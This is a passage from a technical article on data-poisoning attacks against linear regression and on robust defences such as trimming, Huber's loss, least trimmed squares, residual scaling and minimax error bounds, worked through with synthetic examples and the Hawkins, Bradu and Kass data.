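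Swamping is especially harmful here because it affects extreme clean points. Hoaglin and Welsch note that the most extreme points usually carry the most information about a slope, so deleting one can make the estimate much less precise. In this example, the deleted points were also the only ones that directly conflicted with the poisons.

The sum of squares falls in every round, as the proof for the concentration step guarantees, but it falls towards a local minimum of 333 rather than the global minimum of zero. The 75 clean points lie exactly on y = 0, and no other set of 75 points lies on a single line, so y = 0 still minimizes the least-trimmed-squares criterion. The search fails to find this line, even though in this noise-free example it would remain the minimizer until nearly half of the data were poisoned.

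A poisoned share of 25% is close to the threshold at which trimming fails. The thirteenth-largest clean residual is about 0.01% larger than the residuals of the poisoned points. Had it been slightly smaller than theirs, successive trims would have kept 12 poisoned points, then 11, then 5, then none. With 20 poisoned points instead of 25, the second trim removes them all, and with 30 it keeps them all. TRIM starts from a random 75 points rather than all 100, so near the threshold its success would depend on which points it drew.

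### Tests near the tipping point

TRIM fails above a poison share of about 24% in a synthetic example by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, and the failure looks similar. Their clean points had one feature, x, drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, and recorded values of 0.8x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. They compared poison shares of 20%, 24% and 30%.

The edge-cluster example supports their suspicion that the poisons shift the fit too far, but it suggests that trimming can fail even when the clean points' average error is well below that of the poisons. At a 25% share of poisons, the mean squared residual in the first fit is 8.2 for the clean points and 18.4 for the poisons, yet repeated trimming still ends with every poison in the retained set. Trimming fails if the clean points that keep the fit from shifting toward the poisons have larger residuals than the poisons do.

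The closeness of 24% and 25% means little, because the edge cluster has no noise and its threshold depends on where the poisons lie. At x = 0, the same poisons would have ordinary leverage, and trimming would remove them at any share below 50%. Beyond x = 1, they would defeat trimming at a lower share than at the edge.

### What Huber's loss can and cannot limit

Huber's loss does surprisingly well on the edge cluster. With its cap k set to 1, the fit is about y = 0.41 + 1.19x. The poisoned points have residuals of 8.4 and no clean point has a residual above 1.6, so a cutoff of 5 separates the two groups perfectly. Raising the poisoned points from y = 10 to y = 1,000 would not move this line.

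Moving the poisons sideways does change the fit, because their pull on the slope grows in proportion to x. At x = 1, the 25 poisons exert a total pull of 25k on the slope. The clean points can counter at most about 33k while also balancing the poisons' pull on the constant. Once the poisons lie beyond x = 4/3, their pull exceeds that limit, and the fit must pass within k of every poison, however high the poisons are. An attacker who can choose both the features and the recorded values can therefore make the slope as steep as they like and still leave the poisons with small residuals.

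Statisticians first responded by also giving a small weight to points with outlying features. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, these generalised versions of Huber's method are quick to compute and robust to a small share of outliers. However, in versions where a point's pull on the fit never declines as its residual grows, the breakdown point falls towards zero as the number of features increases.

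### The Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data

In 1984 Douglas Hawkins, Dan Bradu and Gordon Kass published an artificial dataset that has become a standard test for masking. It has 75 points and three features, and SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* lists them all:

- Points 1–10 have features near (10, 20, 30) and recorded values near 10. They are the outliers, and make up 13% of the data.
- Points 11–14 have features even further out, but recorded values near 0.
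- Points 15–75 have features between 0 and 3.4 and recorded values between −1 and 1.

A model that predicts 0 everywhere fits the last 65 points well. Statisticians call points 11–14 good leverage points because their features are unusual but their recorded values agree with the majority. Points 1–10 are bad leverage points.

Least squares on the listed data gives approximately

y = −0.39 + 0.24x₁ − 0.33x₂ + 0.38x₃

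The ten bad points lie about 10 units from the clean relationship, but their residuals from this fit are only between 2.6 and 4.5. The three largest residuals in the dataset belong to good points: −9.4 for point 12, −7.8 for point 11 and −6.1 for point 13. A defender who knew there were ten outliers and dropped the ten points with the largest residuals would remove all four good leverage points and only six of the bad ones.

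The next fit would then be worse. Only the good leverage points keep the bad points' residuals as high as they are. If the 61 central points were the only clean data, the four surviving bad points would have an average residual below 0.2, by the formula δ/(1 + pg).

Leverage does not identify the bad points either. SAS reports that only points 12, 13 and 14 have large leverage, and all three are good. The ten bad points have leverages of about 0.06 to 0.09, below the warning level of 0.107, because their influence on the fit is split among them.

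She and Owen used these data to test two ways of estimating how far each recorded value had been shifted. Their first method penalises the absolute size of the shifts, and they prove that it gives the same fit as Huber's loss. It got the leverage points backwards, estimating shifts of −7.6 to −9.7 for the four good ones and zero for the ten bad ones, and no setting of the penalty fixed this. Their second method sets the estimated shift equal to the residual if the residual is above a threshold, and to zero otherwise. With the noise scale taken from least trimmed squares, it found shifts of 9.7 to 10.8 for the ten bad points and zero for all the others.

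The second method's loss is nonconvex, so it can have several local minima, whereas every local minimum of Huber's loss is global. She and Owen cite Rousseeuw and Leroy's view that a convex criterion is inherently incompatible with robustness. A defender who wants resistance to bad leverage points therefore has to accept the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum, as the trimming loop did.

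### Starting from many small subsets

The most direct remedy is to start the search in many places. In the edge-cluster example, two points chosen at random are both clean 56% of the time, and any two clean points give the line y = 0 exactly. The chance that ten random pairs all include a poisoned point is about three in ten thousand. In the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, a fit needs four points, and 56% of sets of four contain none of the bad ones. The fast algorithm for least trimmed squares uses 500 starts, so it would almost certainly draw many clean sets in both cases.

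Clean starts become rare as the number of features grows, and noise limits the accuracy of the starting fits. A line through two noisy points is no more accurate when the points come from a million records than from a hundred, so a fixed number of starts does not give ever better starting fits as the dataset grows. Hawkins and Olive (2002), in *Inconsistency of Resampling Algorithms for High Breakdown Regression Estimators*, consider standard resampling inadequate for large datasets with many features. They propose a different algorithm that becomes more effective as the sample grows, even if the share of contamination stays the same.

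Concentration steps can rescue a start that contains a few poisons, but they work less well when the poisons form a group. Scattered poisons tend to pull the fit in different directions, so fitting some of them does not shrink the residuals of the rest. Clustered poisons all pull towards the same wrong fit, as in the table of repeated trims. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* reports that the available methods based on least trimmed squares often fail to detect masked groups of high-leverage outliers in finite samples. Its alternative, which adds a penalty for each point it trims, appears less sensitive to masking. However, exact solutions are infeasible even for moderately large problems, so it also relies on an approximate search.

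### Starting from a robust fit

Another remedy is to start from a fit with a high breakdown point, apply a cutoff to its residuals, and refit, as in the second stage of least trimmed squares. In the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, the first ten points then have residuals near 10 and the four good leverage points have residuals near zero.

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* explains that it makes sense to begin with the fit instead of the outliers because finding enough good points to fit a model is easier than finding all the bad ones. In the edge-cluster example, two clean points are enough to fit the model.

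She and Owen say that nearly all the methods that detect outliers through robust residuals begin with a high-breakdown fit, and their own method needs one too. The main obstacle is computing time, which typically grows exponentially with the number of features, and most published examples have ten features or fewer. For larger problems, She and Owen used a faster procedure by Daniel Peña and Victor Yohai, but its breakdown point is not firmly established.

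A high-breakdown estimator also protects only against the share of poisoned points it was set for. If there were 30 poisons in the edge cluster and 75 clean points, least trimmed squares that keeps the usual three quarters of the data would have to include at least three poisons.

Yes-or-no features can give clean points large residuals even without an attack. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* warns that standard robust regression may ignore a feature that is 0 for 90% of the points and 1 for the other 10%. A genetic variant carried by a tenth of the Warfarin patients would be such a feature. If the robust fit ignores it, the carriers may all have large residuals, and a filter based on that fit would remove the only records the model could use to learn their dose.

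### Plotting residuals against distance

Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) proposed a plot that shows the robust residuals and the unusualness of the features together. The vertical axis is each point's residual from a robust fit, divided by a robust noise scale. The horizontal axis is its robust distance,

RD(x) = √( (x − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂) )

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are robust estimates of the centre and spread of the features. One common way to get them is the minimum covariance determinant, which finds the h points with the most compact features and uses their mean and rescaled covariance. With the ordinary mean and covariance instead, the formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, or MD. SAS quotes its relationship to leverage from Rousseeuw and van Zomeren:

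hᵢ = MDᵢ²/(N − 1) + 1/N

Masking can therefore shrink outliers' Mahalanobis distances in the same way as it shrinks their leverage. In the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, the ten bad points have Mahalanobis distances of about 1.9 to 2.3, below the usual cutoff of 3.06 for three features. Their robust distances are about 30 to 33.

The software described in *RobPy* (2024) draws the plot with horizontal lines at ±2.5 and a vertical line at the distance that 2.5% of normally distributed points would exceed. The lines divide the data into four groups:

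| | Ordinary features | Outlying features |
|---|---|---|
| Small robust residual | Regular points (15–75 in the 1984 data) | Good leverage points (11–14) |
| Large robust residual | Vertical outliers (none) | Bad leverage points (1–10) |

The plot shows a defender which points are bad and which distant points to keep. A filter that deleted every point with unusual features would lose the good leverage points, which do most to determine the slopes. But the plot is only as reliable as the robust fit. If that fit passes through the poisoned points, they will appear as good leverage points, and the clean points that conflict with them will appear as bad ones.

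The distance axis also has limits. Rousseeuw and Hubert say that the minimum covariance determinant requires more points than features and works best with more than five times as many. They recommend other methods, such as a regularised version, for data with more than about 20 features. The house-price tests by Jagielski and colleagues used about 470 training records and 275 features, well outside that range. According to *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), the usual cutoff often flags too many points even with few features, so a large distance alone is weak evidence that a record is poisoned.

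A tight cluster of poisons can pull even a robust estimate of the centre towards it. In the edge-cluster example, the most compact set of 75 points consists of the 25 poisons and the 50 clean points nearest to them. The estimated centre moves from 0 to about 0.56, and the poisons look more ordinary than many clean points. A robust regression still gives the poisons residuals of 10, so they stand out vertically despite their ordinary horizontal positions.

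Hawkins and Olive recommend running several kinds of estimator, including ordinary least squares, because together they often reveal problems that no single one can detect. In the edge-cluster example, least squares gives a slope of 4.29, repeated trimming gives 6.00 and many small starts give zero, so the defender would see that the three results can't all be right. The trimmed sum of squares is 333 for repeated trimming and zero for many small starts, so the many-starts fit matches its retained points better.

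All of these remedies are meant to improve the reference fit. They cannot guarantee separation because, as She and Owen point out, the residuals of good and outlying points may overlap even when the defender knows the true coefficients.

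## What happens when clean points have large residuals too?

Suppose the defender knows the true relationship and measures every residual from it, which rules out masking and swamping. A poisoned point's residual is then its actual distance from the truth, and whether a cutoff works depends on the clean residuals. These can be large because the noise has heavy tails or is stronger in some parts of the data, because the model has the wrong shape, or because a small group of clean points follows a different relationship.

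### Heavy-tailed noise

The usual cutoffs of 2.24 or 2.5 noise scales assume normal noise, in which extreme values are very rare. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, or t₃, is a common model of noise with heavier tails. The table compares the two distributions, scaled to the same median absolute residual. Its unit is the noise scale a defender would estimate from that median.

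| | Normal noise | t₃ noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean points beyond 2.5 units | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Clean points beyond 4 units | 0.006% | 2.0% |
| Distance that one clean point in 1,000 exceeds | 3.3 | 11 |
| Distance that one clean point in a million exceeds | 4.9 | 115 |

Orujov (2026), in *Group recovery after trimming, and level-free flagging, in robust clusterwise regression*, applied a cutoff of 2.5 to simulated data with t₃ noise and no outliers. The filter flagged 6.5% of the points, which is consistent with the first row.

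Collecting more data makes the problem worse. With t₃ noise, a poisoned point 50 units from the line would almost certainly have the largest residual in a dataset of 1,000 points, but in a dataset of a million, about a dozen clean points would have larger residuals.

Removing clean but extreme points can make a fit more precise, because least squares gives them a great deal of influence. In simulations in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (Oliveira and Resende, 2023), a regression based on trimmed means often did better than ordinary least squares.

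### Noise that varies across the data

Suppose 1,000 clean points are scattered around a known line with normally distributed noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 900 of them and 5 for the other 100, which might represent patients whose doses are hard to predict. An attacker adds 50 poisoned points, each 4 units above the line, placing 45 among the low-noise points and 5 among the high-noise points. The poisoned points make up about 4.8% of the resulting dataset.

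About 42% of the noisy group lies more than 4 units from the line, compared with one in 16,000 of the quiet group. A defender who knows there are 50 poisoned points and trims the 50 largest residuals will first remove 42 clean points, nearly all from the noisy group. The trim then removes only 8 poisoned points and leaves the other 42 in the training set.

A filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned points with residuals above the cutoff, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean points above it.

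| Cutoff | Detection rate | False positives, quiet group | False positives, noisy group | False positives, all clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100% | 1.2% | 62% | 7.3% |
| 3.9 | 100% | 0.01% | 44% | 4.4% |
| 4.1 | 0% | 0.004% | 41% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every cutoff gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned point has a larger residual than a randomly chosen clean point. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

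In this example the AUROC is 0.958 overall but only 0.58 within the noisy group, where the filter is barely better than guessing. Clean points also outnumber poisoned ones twenty to one, so a false-positive rate of 4.4% means flagging 44 clean points, nearly as many as there are poisoned points. Researchers therefore often also report precision, the share of flagged points that are poisoned. The area under the curve of precision against the detection rate, or AUPRC, drops sharply when clean points fill the top of the ranking.

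### Dividing by a local noise scale

The obvious remedy is to judge each residual by the noise around it. If σ(x) is the noise scale for cases with features x, the score is

|r| / σ(x)

With the true scales, the 45 poisons in the low-noise group score 4 and the 5 in the high-noise group score 0.8. Clean points now have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Trimming the 50 highest scores removes the 45 poisons in the low-noise group and 5 clean points, instead of 8 poisons and 42 clean points. The 5 poisons in the high-noise group remain because their scores are typical of clean points.

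The AUROC is still 0.958. Scaling moved the mistakes from the top of the ranking, where clean points displaced poisoned ones, to the bottom, where a few poisoned points rank among the clean ones. The AUROC weights both kinds of mistake equally, although the first does far more harm to a filter that removes the top-ranked points.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, gives a formula for the poison share after trimming. If a filter keeps a share p_c of the clean points and p_d of the poisons, the new share is

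ε p_d / ((1 − ε) p_c + ε p_d)

In the example, trimming by raw residuals lowers the poison share from 4.8% to only 4.2%, while trimming by scaled residuals lowers it to 0.5%. If p_d equals p_c, the poison share stays the same no matter how many points the defender discards.

Of course, defenders don't know σ(x). Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, estimate two quantities for each point. The first, û(x), is how much the prediction varies when they refit the model to random resamples of the data, which is large where there are few similar cases. The second, σ̂(x), is the typical size of a residual at x, which they get by training another model to predict it. Their score is

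|r| / (û(x) + σ̂(x))

They compute each point's r from a model that did not train on that point. In one synthetic dataset with 27 errors, the scaled residual found 19 and the plain residual found 6. In simulations with uneven noise and errors of −3, scaling lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.95 but raised the AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.88. With errors of −2, the AUPRC rose from 0.49 to 0.80.

An attacker can distort the local scale too, and a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of one neighbourhood. If all 50 poisons lie among the same 200 quiet points, they make up 20% of the data there. The root-mean-square residual in that neighbourhood rises from 1 to

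√(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4²) = 2

and each poison's score falls from 4 to 2, below the cutoff of 2.5. A local scale based on the median absolute residual rises only to about 1.3, which leaves the poisons with a score of 3. But a median needs a reasonable number of nearby points, and it stops working when poisons make up half of them.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, their score detected about 71% of errors of size 3 when the data used for training and for setting the cutoff were clean. When 10% of those data were wrong, it detected about 5%. The noise scale does not explain the whole drop, because the cutoff also came from contaminated data.

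Their remedy is to remove the points with the worst scores, refit the model and the noise estimates, and repeat, removing a different number of points each time. They keep the version that best predicts the whole dataset, including the removed points. If the poisoned points all shift the fit in the same direction, the poisoned model can score best on this test, for the same reason that it can in cross-validation.

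The procedure was better at choosing how many points to remove than which ones. When the noise was uneven and 10% of the points had errors, it removed 11% to 12% of the points using the scaled score. By the reported averages, about half of the removed points had errors when the errors were −3, and less than a fifth did when the errors were −1.

### A model of the wrong shape

Clean points can have large residuals even without noise if the model cannot represent the true relationship. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the defender fits a straight line. The best fit is the flat line y = 1/3. The residuals are −1/3 in the middle of the range and 2/3 at both ends, so a filter that discards the points with the largest absolute residuals removes only points near the ends until it has discarded about 18% of the data.

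If the defender trims 10%, the filter removes every point with x beyond ±0.9, and these are the points that could have shown that the relationship was curved. The refitted line drops to 0.27, and its error at the ends grows from 0.67 to 0.73.

A poisoned record can also have a smaller residual than the clean records around it. A record at x = 1 with a value of 1/3 is badly wrong, but it lies exactly on the fitted flat line, so its residual is zero, while the clean records beside it have the largest residuals in the dataset. The poisoned record doesn't distort the flat line. But if the defender drops the records with the largest residuals and later fits a curve to the rest, the poisoned record will be the only evidence about that end of the range.

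According to *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026), residual-based methods require a well-specified model and corrupted values that are outliers, and trimming also requires a known corruption rate. The paper tested models whose predictions feed into a later decision, such as choosing the shortest path. Robust regression methods beat all the others when the corruption was random noise, but did much worse than a model with no defence when the corruption pushed values in a chosen direction.

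### Small legitimate groups

When a tenth of the clean cases follow a different relationship from the rest, their residuals form a second, smaller cluster away from zero. A group of patients who need 10 mg more than the model predicts has the same residuals as a group of false records with doses 10 mg too high, so no cutoff can keep the patients and discard the false records.

*Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection* (2025) illustrates the problem by applying a filter based on distances between distributions to data with a majority group, a minority group and some clear outliers. As the threshold tightened, the filter removed the outliers, then the whole minority, and finally all but the most typical members of the majority.

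Orujov measured the same effect in regression, on data where each point follows one of several lines. An established method, TCLUST-REG, fits all the lines at once and discards a fixed share of the points. Orujov set that share to 40%, then restored the discarded points that fitted well. The table gives the lowest average accuracy found with up to 20% outliers, where accuracy is the share of clean points assigned to the right line.

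| Smaller group's share of the clean data | Accuracy after trimming and reinstatement | Accuracy after a further recovery step |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 15% or 20% | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Trimming only 25% still lost the small groups, with an accuracy as low as 0.60 when there were no outliers at all.

The recovery step in the last column looks for a missing group among the discarded points:

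1. Find a line that many of the discarded points lie close to.
2. Check that they crowd around it, and don't just fill a band evenly.
3. Try the new line in place of each existing one, and keep it if the data become sufficiently more likely.

This works well against scattered errors, but poisoned points that lie on a line of their own could pass the same test. Even random outliers sometimes passed it. In one design with 35% outliers, the recovery step accepted dense bands of them as groups, which lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.72.

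One of Orujov's real datasets shows why the choice can require outside knowledge. It records the quantities and values of monthly European Union imports of a fishery product. With two lines, at prices of about 13 and 17, the filter flagged 11% of the 651 shipments analysed, most of them unusually cheap. The recovery step showed that the cheap shipments had a consistent price of about 9, and afterwards only 3% of shipments remained flagged. Orujov leaves it to subject experts to decide whether the cheap shipments reflect a real price level or anomalous declarations.

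Clean data can look suspicious even when it comes from a large group. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) studied groups of four to six hospitals that train a shared model by combining updates from each site. With no attacker present, most of the robust methods for combining updates gave less influence to the hospital whose updates were furthest from the rest. This was the smallest hospital for heart disease, with 30 training patients, but the largest for skin images, with 53% of the training data. On the skin images, taking the median of the updates more than halved the largest hospital's influence compared with a plain average, and the shared model's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3%.

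Classification studies have found similar patterns. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that correctly labelled medical images from two rare classes had higher losses than most mislabelled images. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that a filter designed to protect privacy removed images from minority groups more often than other images, and that the model then performed worse on those groups.

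The harm to minorities is not universal, though. Guha, Khan and colleagues ran more than 26,000 model evaluations on census, financial and health data for *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They looked for unusual feature values instead of large residuals, and replaced those values with typical ones. Apart from missing values, data problems did not generally correlate with membership of a disadvantaged group. Cleaning outliers usually reduced accuracy and had no significant effect on fairness, but the significant effects that did occur were more often harmful than beneficial.

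Researchers who know which points are clean can check for this by comparing the share of clean points that a filter keeps in each group. *Picket* (2020) did so on two demographic datasets, and its own filter's keep rates for the majority and minority mostly differed by less than five percentage points. In the example with two noise scales, trimming the 50 points with the largest raw residuals keeps nearly all of the quiet group but only 58% of the noisy one.

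### What the discarded points cost

The first harm is lower accuracy where data are already scarce. Losing 42 of 1,000 records hardly affects an overall average, but all 42 come from a group of 100. If the model has to learn something specific to that group, it has only 58 records to learn from.

Methods designed to protect small groups often give more weight to points with high losses, whereas trimming removes them. *DORO* (2021) found that this extra weight makes the methods sensitive to outliers, which also have high losses. A defender who wants robustness and good predictions for rare cases therefore has reason both to remove high-loss points and to give them more weight.

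Removing points with large residuals also understates the noise. In the noisy group, the remaining clean records have a standard deviation of about 2.2 instead of 5. A 95% prediction interval based on that figure would contain only about 61% of new cases from the group.

Wang studied this problem for conformal prediction, which builds prediction intervals from the residuals of held-out data. Let F(t) be the share of all clean points with residuals of size t or less, F_keep(t) the same share among the clean points that survive the filter, and K an indicator that equals 1 when a point survives. Then

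F_keep(t) − F(t) = Cov(1{|r| ≤ t}, K) / p_c

Filtering clean points causes no distortion if whether a point is kept is unrelated to the size of its residual. A residual filter makes the two as closely related as possible. If it removes the share q of clean points with the largest residuals, an interval built from the remaining points to cover 90% of new cases will cover 0.9(1 − q) of them, which is 81% when q is 10%. This holds for any noise distribution without ties.

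The same mistake can carry over to the next round of filtering. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) warns that removing the largest scores from a reference set can make a detector raise too many false alarms on new data. A defender who sets each new cutoff from previously trimmed data could therefore discard more clean points each time they retrain.

Third, trimming biases the fit when the discarded points are not symmetric around it. Prices and doses, for example, can be far above the usual level but never below zero. Suppose the noise follows an exponential distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero, with standard deviation σ. Its residuals never fall below −σ but can be very large above zero. Trimming the largest 5% removes only high values and lowers the mean of the rest by 0.16σ. To lower an untrimmed mean by that much, an attacker would need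 5% of the data to be points about 3σ below the true mean.

Giving suspicious points less weight can be gentler than discarding them. *LWCal* (2026) compared the two approaches for calibrating a classifier's probabilities when some labels were wrong. Keeping only the best-fitting 80% to 90% of the points worked better than keeping them all, but the result depended on the cutoff, and trimming could remove legitimate hard cases. Reducing the weight of suspicious points gave a better overall trade-off.

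### Does noise that hides poisons also blunt them?

The loan data suggest that poisoning may do less damage when clean points already have large residuals. They fitted poorly even before poisoning, but suffered less from it than the house data did. Jagielski and colleagues tried several versions of their attack on lasso models, with all recorded values between 0 and 1. At a poison share of 20%, mean squared errors ranged from 0.027 to 0.038 on the loan data and from 0.052 to 0.369 on the house data. The highest of these correspond to a typical error of about 19% of the full range for the loans and 61% for the houses.

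They suggest that when clean data lie close to the regression line, an attacker may be able to place poisons further from them. This is plausible, but the house data also have about three times as many features, which gives poisons in the corners of the feature space more leverage. Comparing two datasets is therefore not enough to determine how much of the difference is due to noise.

Noise seems mainly to reduce the relative damage from poisoning. In the case without features, a share ε of poisons at distance δ from the clean mean shifts the estimated mean by εδ, whatever the noise. If 10% of the points are poisons half the range away, the shift is 0.05 and the mean squared error rises by 0.0025. The same increase is 83% of a clean error of 0.003, but only 8% of a clean error of 0.03.

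Suggala and colleagues note that the minimum error under full corruption is of order εσ, so noise also increases the damage that no defence can prevent. But an attacker whose poisoned points must stay within a fixed range gains little from this increase once the noise fills most of that range.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can resist poisoning when the classes are far apart and have low variance, and when attackers can choose only from a small set of points. Low variance helps because the boundary between two distant, compact classes can move somewhat without misclassifying any points. The result does not carry over directly to regression, where every shift of the line changes the predictions.

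In the example with two noise scales, the poisons hidden by noise have less influence on the model, provided that the defender also uses the local scale when fitting it. Standard weighted least squares gives each point a weight of 1/σ(x)². The five poisons that survive in the noisy group then have a weight of 1/25 each, so together they affect a shared line less than a single poison in the quiet group would.

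This protection disappears if the noisy group needs a parameter of its own, such as the effect of a rare genetic variant. Only that group's records determine the parameter, and they all have the same low weight. Five poisoned records among 100 honest ones then shift the group's average by 0.19 units, which is less than the error of about 0.5 that noise in the honest records typically causes. But with 100 times as much data and the same share of poisoned records, the error from noise falls to 0.05, while the shift stays at 0.19.

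## How much damage can poisons do within the normal spread of residuals?

Even when noise is equally strong everywhere, poisons can have smaller residuals than many clean points. Suppose that clean points scatter around a true line with normal noise of scale σ, and that 10% of all points are poisons, each 1.5σ above the line. About 13% of the clean points, or 12% of the whole dataset, lie further from the line than the poisons do. If a defender who knows the true line trims the 10% of points furthest from it, every discarded point is clean, and the poison share rises from 10% to 11%.

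In a model without features, these poisons shift the mean by 0.1 × 1.5σ = 0.15σ. A defender who doesn't know the true mean measures residuals from the shifted one, which makes clean values on the low side look more extreme than they are. The first trim removes nearly twice as many clean values from the low side as from the high side, and the refitted mean is 0.22σ too high. After more rounds the error settles at 0.25σ, with every poison still in the data, so trimming leaves a larger error than the 0.15σ the defender would have had without it.

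A histogram of residuals would expose this attack, because a tenth of the points have the same residual. But poisons can also follow a smooth distribution, which would not produce a spike in the histogram.

### Two true models, one dataset

Take a poison share of 10% again, still without features, and consider two cases. In case A the true mean is 0, and in case B it is 0.28σ. Write p_A and p_B for the two normal curves that describe the clean values. Suppose that in each case the poisons lie where the other case's curve is higher, in proportion to the difference. The data in case A then follow the curve

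(1 − ε)·p_A + (1 − ε)·max(p_B − p_A, 0) = (1 − ε)·max(p_A, p_B)

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so case B produces exactly the same distribution of data.

The second term on the left represents the poisons, so its total has to be ε. That total is 1 − ε times the total variation distance between the curves, which is the area by which one curve rises above the other. The two cases therefore match when

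TV(p_A, p_B) = ε / (1 − ε)

They also match when the distance is smaller, because the attacker can place the spare poisons identically in both cases. For two normal curves with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the distance is 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This distance equals 0.1/0.9 when Δ ≈ 0.28σ.

No method can tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. An estimate cannot be closer than 0.14σ to both 0 and 0.28σ, so every method errs by at least 0.14σ in one of the cases. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) generalizes this argument into a theorem, in which the unavoidable error from contamination is the largest gap between two parameters whose distributions are this close. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) applies the theorem to a single unknown location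 to obtain a limit of order 1/√N + ε.

The same calculation gives the unavoidable error at other poison shares. The last column shows how much that error adds to the mean squared error on new cases, which would otherwise be σ².

| Poison share | Unavoidable error | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.07σ | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 2% |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 10% |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 32% |
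| 40% | 0.97σ | 94% |

With enough data, the median never does worse than this. It moves furthest when all the poisons lie on one side. Its shift m then satisfies (1 − ε)·Φ(m/σ) = 1/2, which gives the same figures. At a poison share of 10%, the best possible guarantee is 0.14σ. The plain mean in the opening example was off by 0.15σ, so a defence could have improved on it very little.

Identifying the poisons is even less promising. In case A they lie 1.4σ above the true mean on average, and only 6% of them lie beyond 2.5σ. Even if the defender knew the true mean and the exact distribution of the poisons, a point 1.5σ above the mean would have only a 32% chance of being a poison, and no point closer than 2.6σ would be more likely poisoned than clean. A defender who removed only points more likely poisoned than clean would catch about 5% of the poisons.

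### From a mean to a regression

Estimating a mean is a special case of regression with a constant term, so the same limit applies to regression. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves that with normal noise, the average squared difference between any method's fitted values and the true values must be at least of order ε²σ².

Uncorrupted features make slopes easier to estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper that when only the responses are corrupted, the best slope error shrinks as the data grow. The two-case argument explains why. Two slopes that differ by s give predictions more than 0.28σ apart once |x| exceeds 0.28σ/s. If only 10% of the responses at those feature values are false, they cannot hide the difference. But the model in that paper has no constant term. A difference of 0.28σ in the constant would stay hidden at every feature value, so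 uncorrupted features do not help in estimating it.

The paper also shows that the advantage for slopes disappears if the share of false values can vary with the features, even when the average share is still ε. The best achievable error is then of order σ(√(d/N) + ε), the same as under full corruption. An attacker who can choose which patients' doses to falsify might well be able to vary the share in this way, because the records of unusual patients are the ones that would have revealed the attack.

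Normal noise is also a favourable case for the defender. Suppose the defender assumes only that clean doses have a standard deviation of at most σ. In case A, every patient needs the standard dose, and 1% of the records are false, each 10σ too high. In case B, one in 99 clean patients needs 10σ more than the standard dose, and the false 1% of records all show the standard dose. Both datasets have 99% of their records at the standard dose and 1% at 10σ above it, so the defender can see the high records but cannot tell whether they are false. The true averages differ by 0.10σ, so every method errs by at least 0.05σ in one of the cases, about four times the figure for normal noise.

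*On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) uses a similar pair of distributions for noise with k bounded moments, meaning the average of |noise|ᵏ has a known upper bound. The two means differ by order ε^(1 − 1/k). If the poison share ε is 1%, the difference is, ignoring constants, 0.1 for k = 2 and 0.03 for k = 4, and it approaches 0.01 as k grows.

A defender who wants to predict the typical dose instead of the average avoids this problem, because the median is the same in both cases. The slopes are also unaffected if extreme doses are equally common among all kinds of patient, because the doses then raise only the constant. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) proves near-optimal guarantees for Huber's loss under full corruption if the defender first filters out unusual features and knows an upper bound on the poison share. In one version, poisons contribute an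 error of order ε√log(1/ε).

Lower limits for other kinds of noise came later. *Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (2022) found none readily available and proved one. The proof requires only that one column of the feature table consist entirely of 1s and −1s, as the column for the constant term does. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) addresses the same question for curved relationships, with noise that may depend on the features.

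### What a fast algorithm can reach

Some methods that reach the lowest possible error take exponential time, so a defender may have to accept a larger error. How much larger depends on what the defender knows about the features.

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) assumes normal features and an attacker who can replace records. If the defender knows the features' covariance (how much they vary and how they move together), a fast algorithm with about d/ε² records has an error of order σε·log(1/ε). The logarithm is about 4.6 when 1% of the records are poisoned. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) reduced the error to order σε for an attacker who can only add records.

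In practice, defenders have to estimate the covariance from poisoned data. With about d²/ε² records, a fast algorithm can achieve an error of order σε·log(1/ε). The 2018 paper gives evidence that with far fewer than d² records, no fast algorithm can get the error below order σ√ε, which is ten times σε at a poison share of 1%. The evidence covers statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. All the then-recent robust methods for high-dimensional data belong to this class. The house-price data have 275 features, so d² is about 76,000, but only 1,460 houses.

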